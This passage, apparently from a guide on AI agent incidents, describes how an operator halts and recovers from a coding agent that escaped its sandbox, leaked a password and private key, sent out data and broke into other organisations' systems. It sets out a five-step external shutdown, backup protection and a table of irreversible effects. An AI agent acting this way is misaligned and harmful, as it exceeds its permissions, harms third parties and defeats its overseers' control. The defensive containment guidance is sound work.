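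Detection was fast, so better monitoring alone wouldn't have shortened the run much. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. It is also building tools to halt evaluations by type of workload, agent or task.

For the repair, ending the loop program isn't enough, because scripts that it started may continue in the background. A complete stop, controlled from outside the sandbox, would take these steps:

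1. Close the proxy's connections, so nothing more leaves while the other steps are under way.
2. Discard any requests that the mediator is still holding.
3. Shut down the agent's virtual machine and any separate machine that runs its tests or child agents.
4. Cancel the access token at the code host.
5. Keep a copy of the disks for the investigation, and let nothing restart until a person approves it.

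If the agent has escaped to the host, shutting down the virtual machine won't stop programs the agent has started there, so the operator has to disconnect the host and switch it off. She can't shut down programs the agent has started on another organisation's computers.

The developer can then restore her files from saved copies. She should return to the version from before the task began, because with gaps in the log she can't tell which later version is clean. An agent that took over the engine in Parallax, Fokou's design, could destroy the saved copies along with the originals. Keeping a copy on another machine, which the mediator has no permission to delete, prevents this.

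Some effects remain whatever she has saved:

| What the agent did | What the operator can still do | What she can't undo |
|---|---|---|
| Changed or deleted files in the repository | Restore the earlier version | Work done since then without a copy |
| Opened a pull request that contains the password | Close it and change the password | Use of the password before the change |
| Sent out the private key | Replace it on every machine that accepts it | Anything that someone has already done with it |
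| Sent out source code or customers' data | Inform the people affected | The disclosure |
| Broke into another organisation's systems | Inform the organisation and help it investigate | The intrusion and any harm it caused |

An operator can make a stolen key useless by issuing a new one, but she can't do the same for the information the key protects, such as a customer's medical history. When deciding what to keep away from an agent, she should therefore start with data she can't replace.

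The last row also involves people who never agreed to run the agent. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, and each of them has to find out what happened on its own systems. An operator whose log has gaps can tell them little about where to look.
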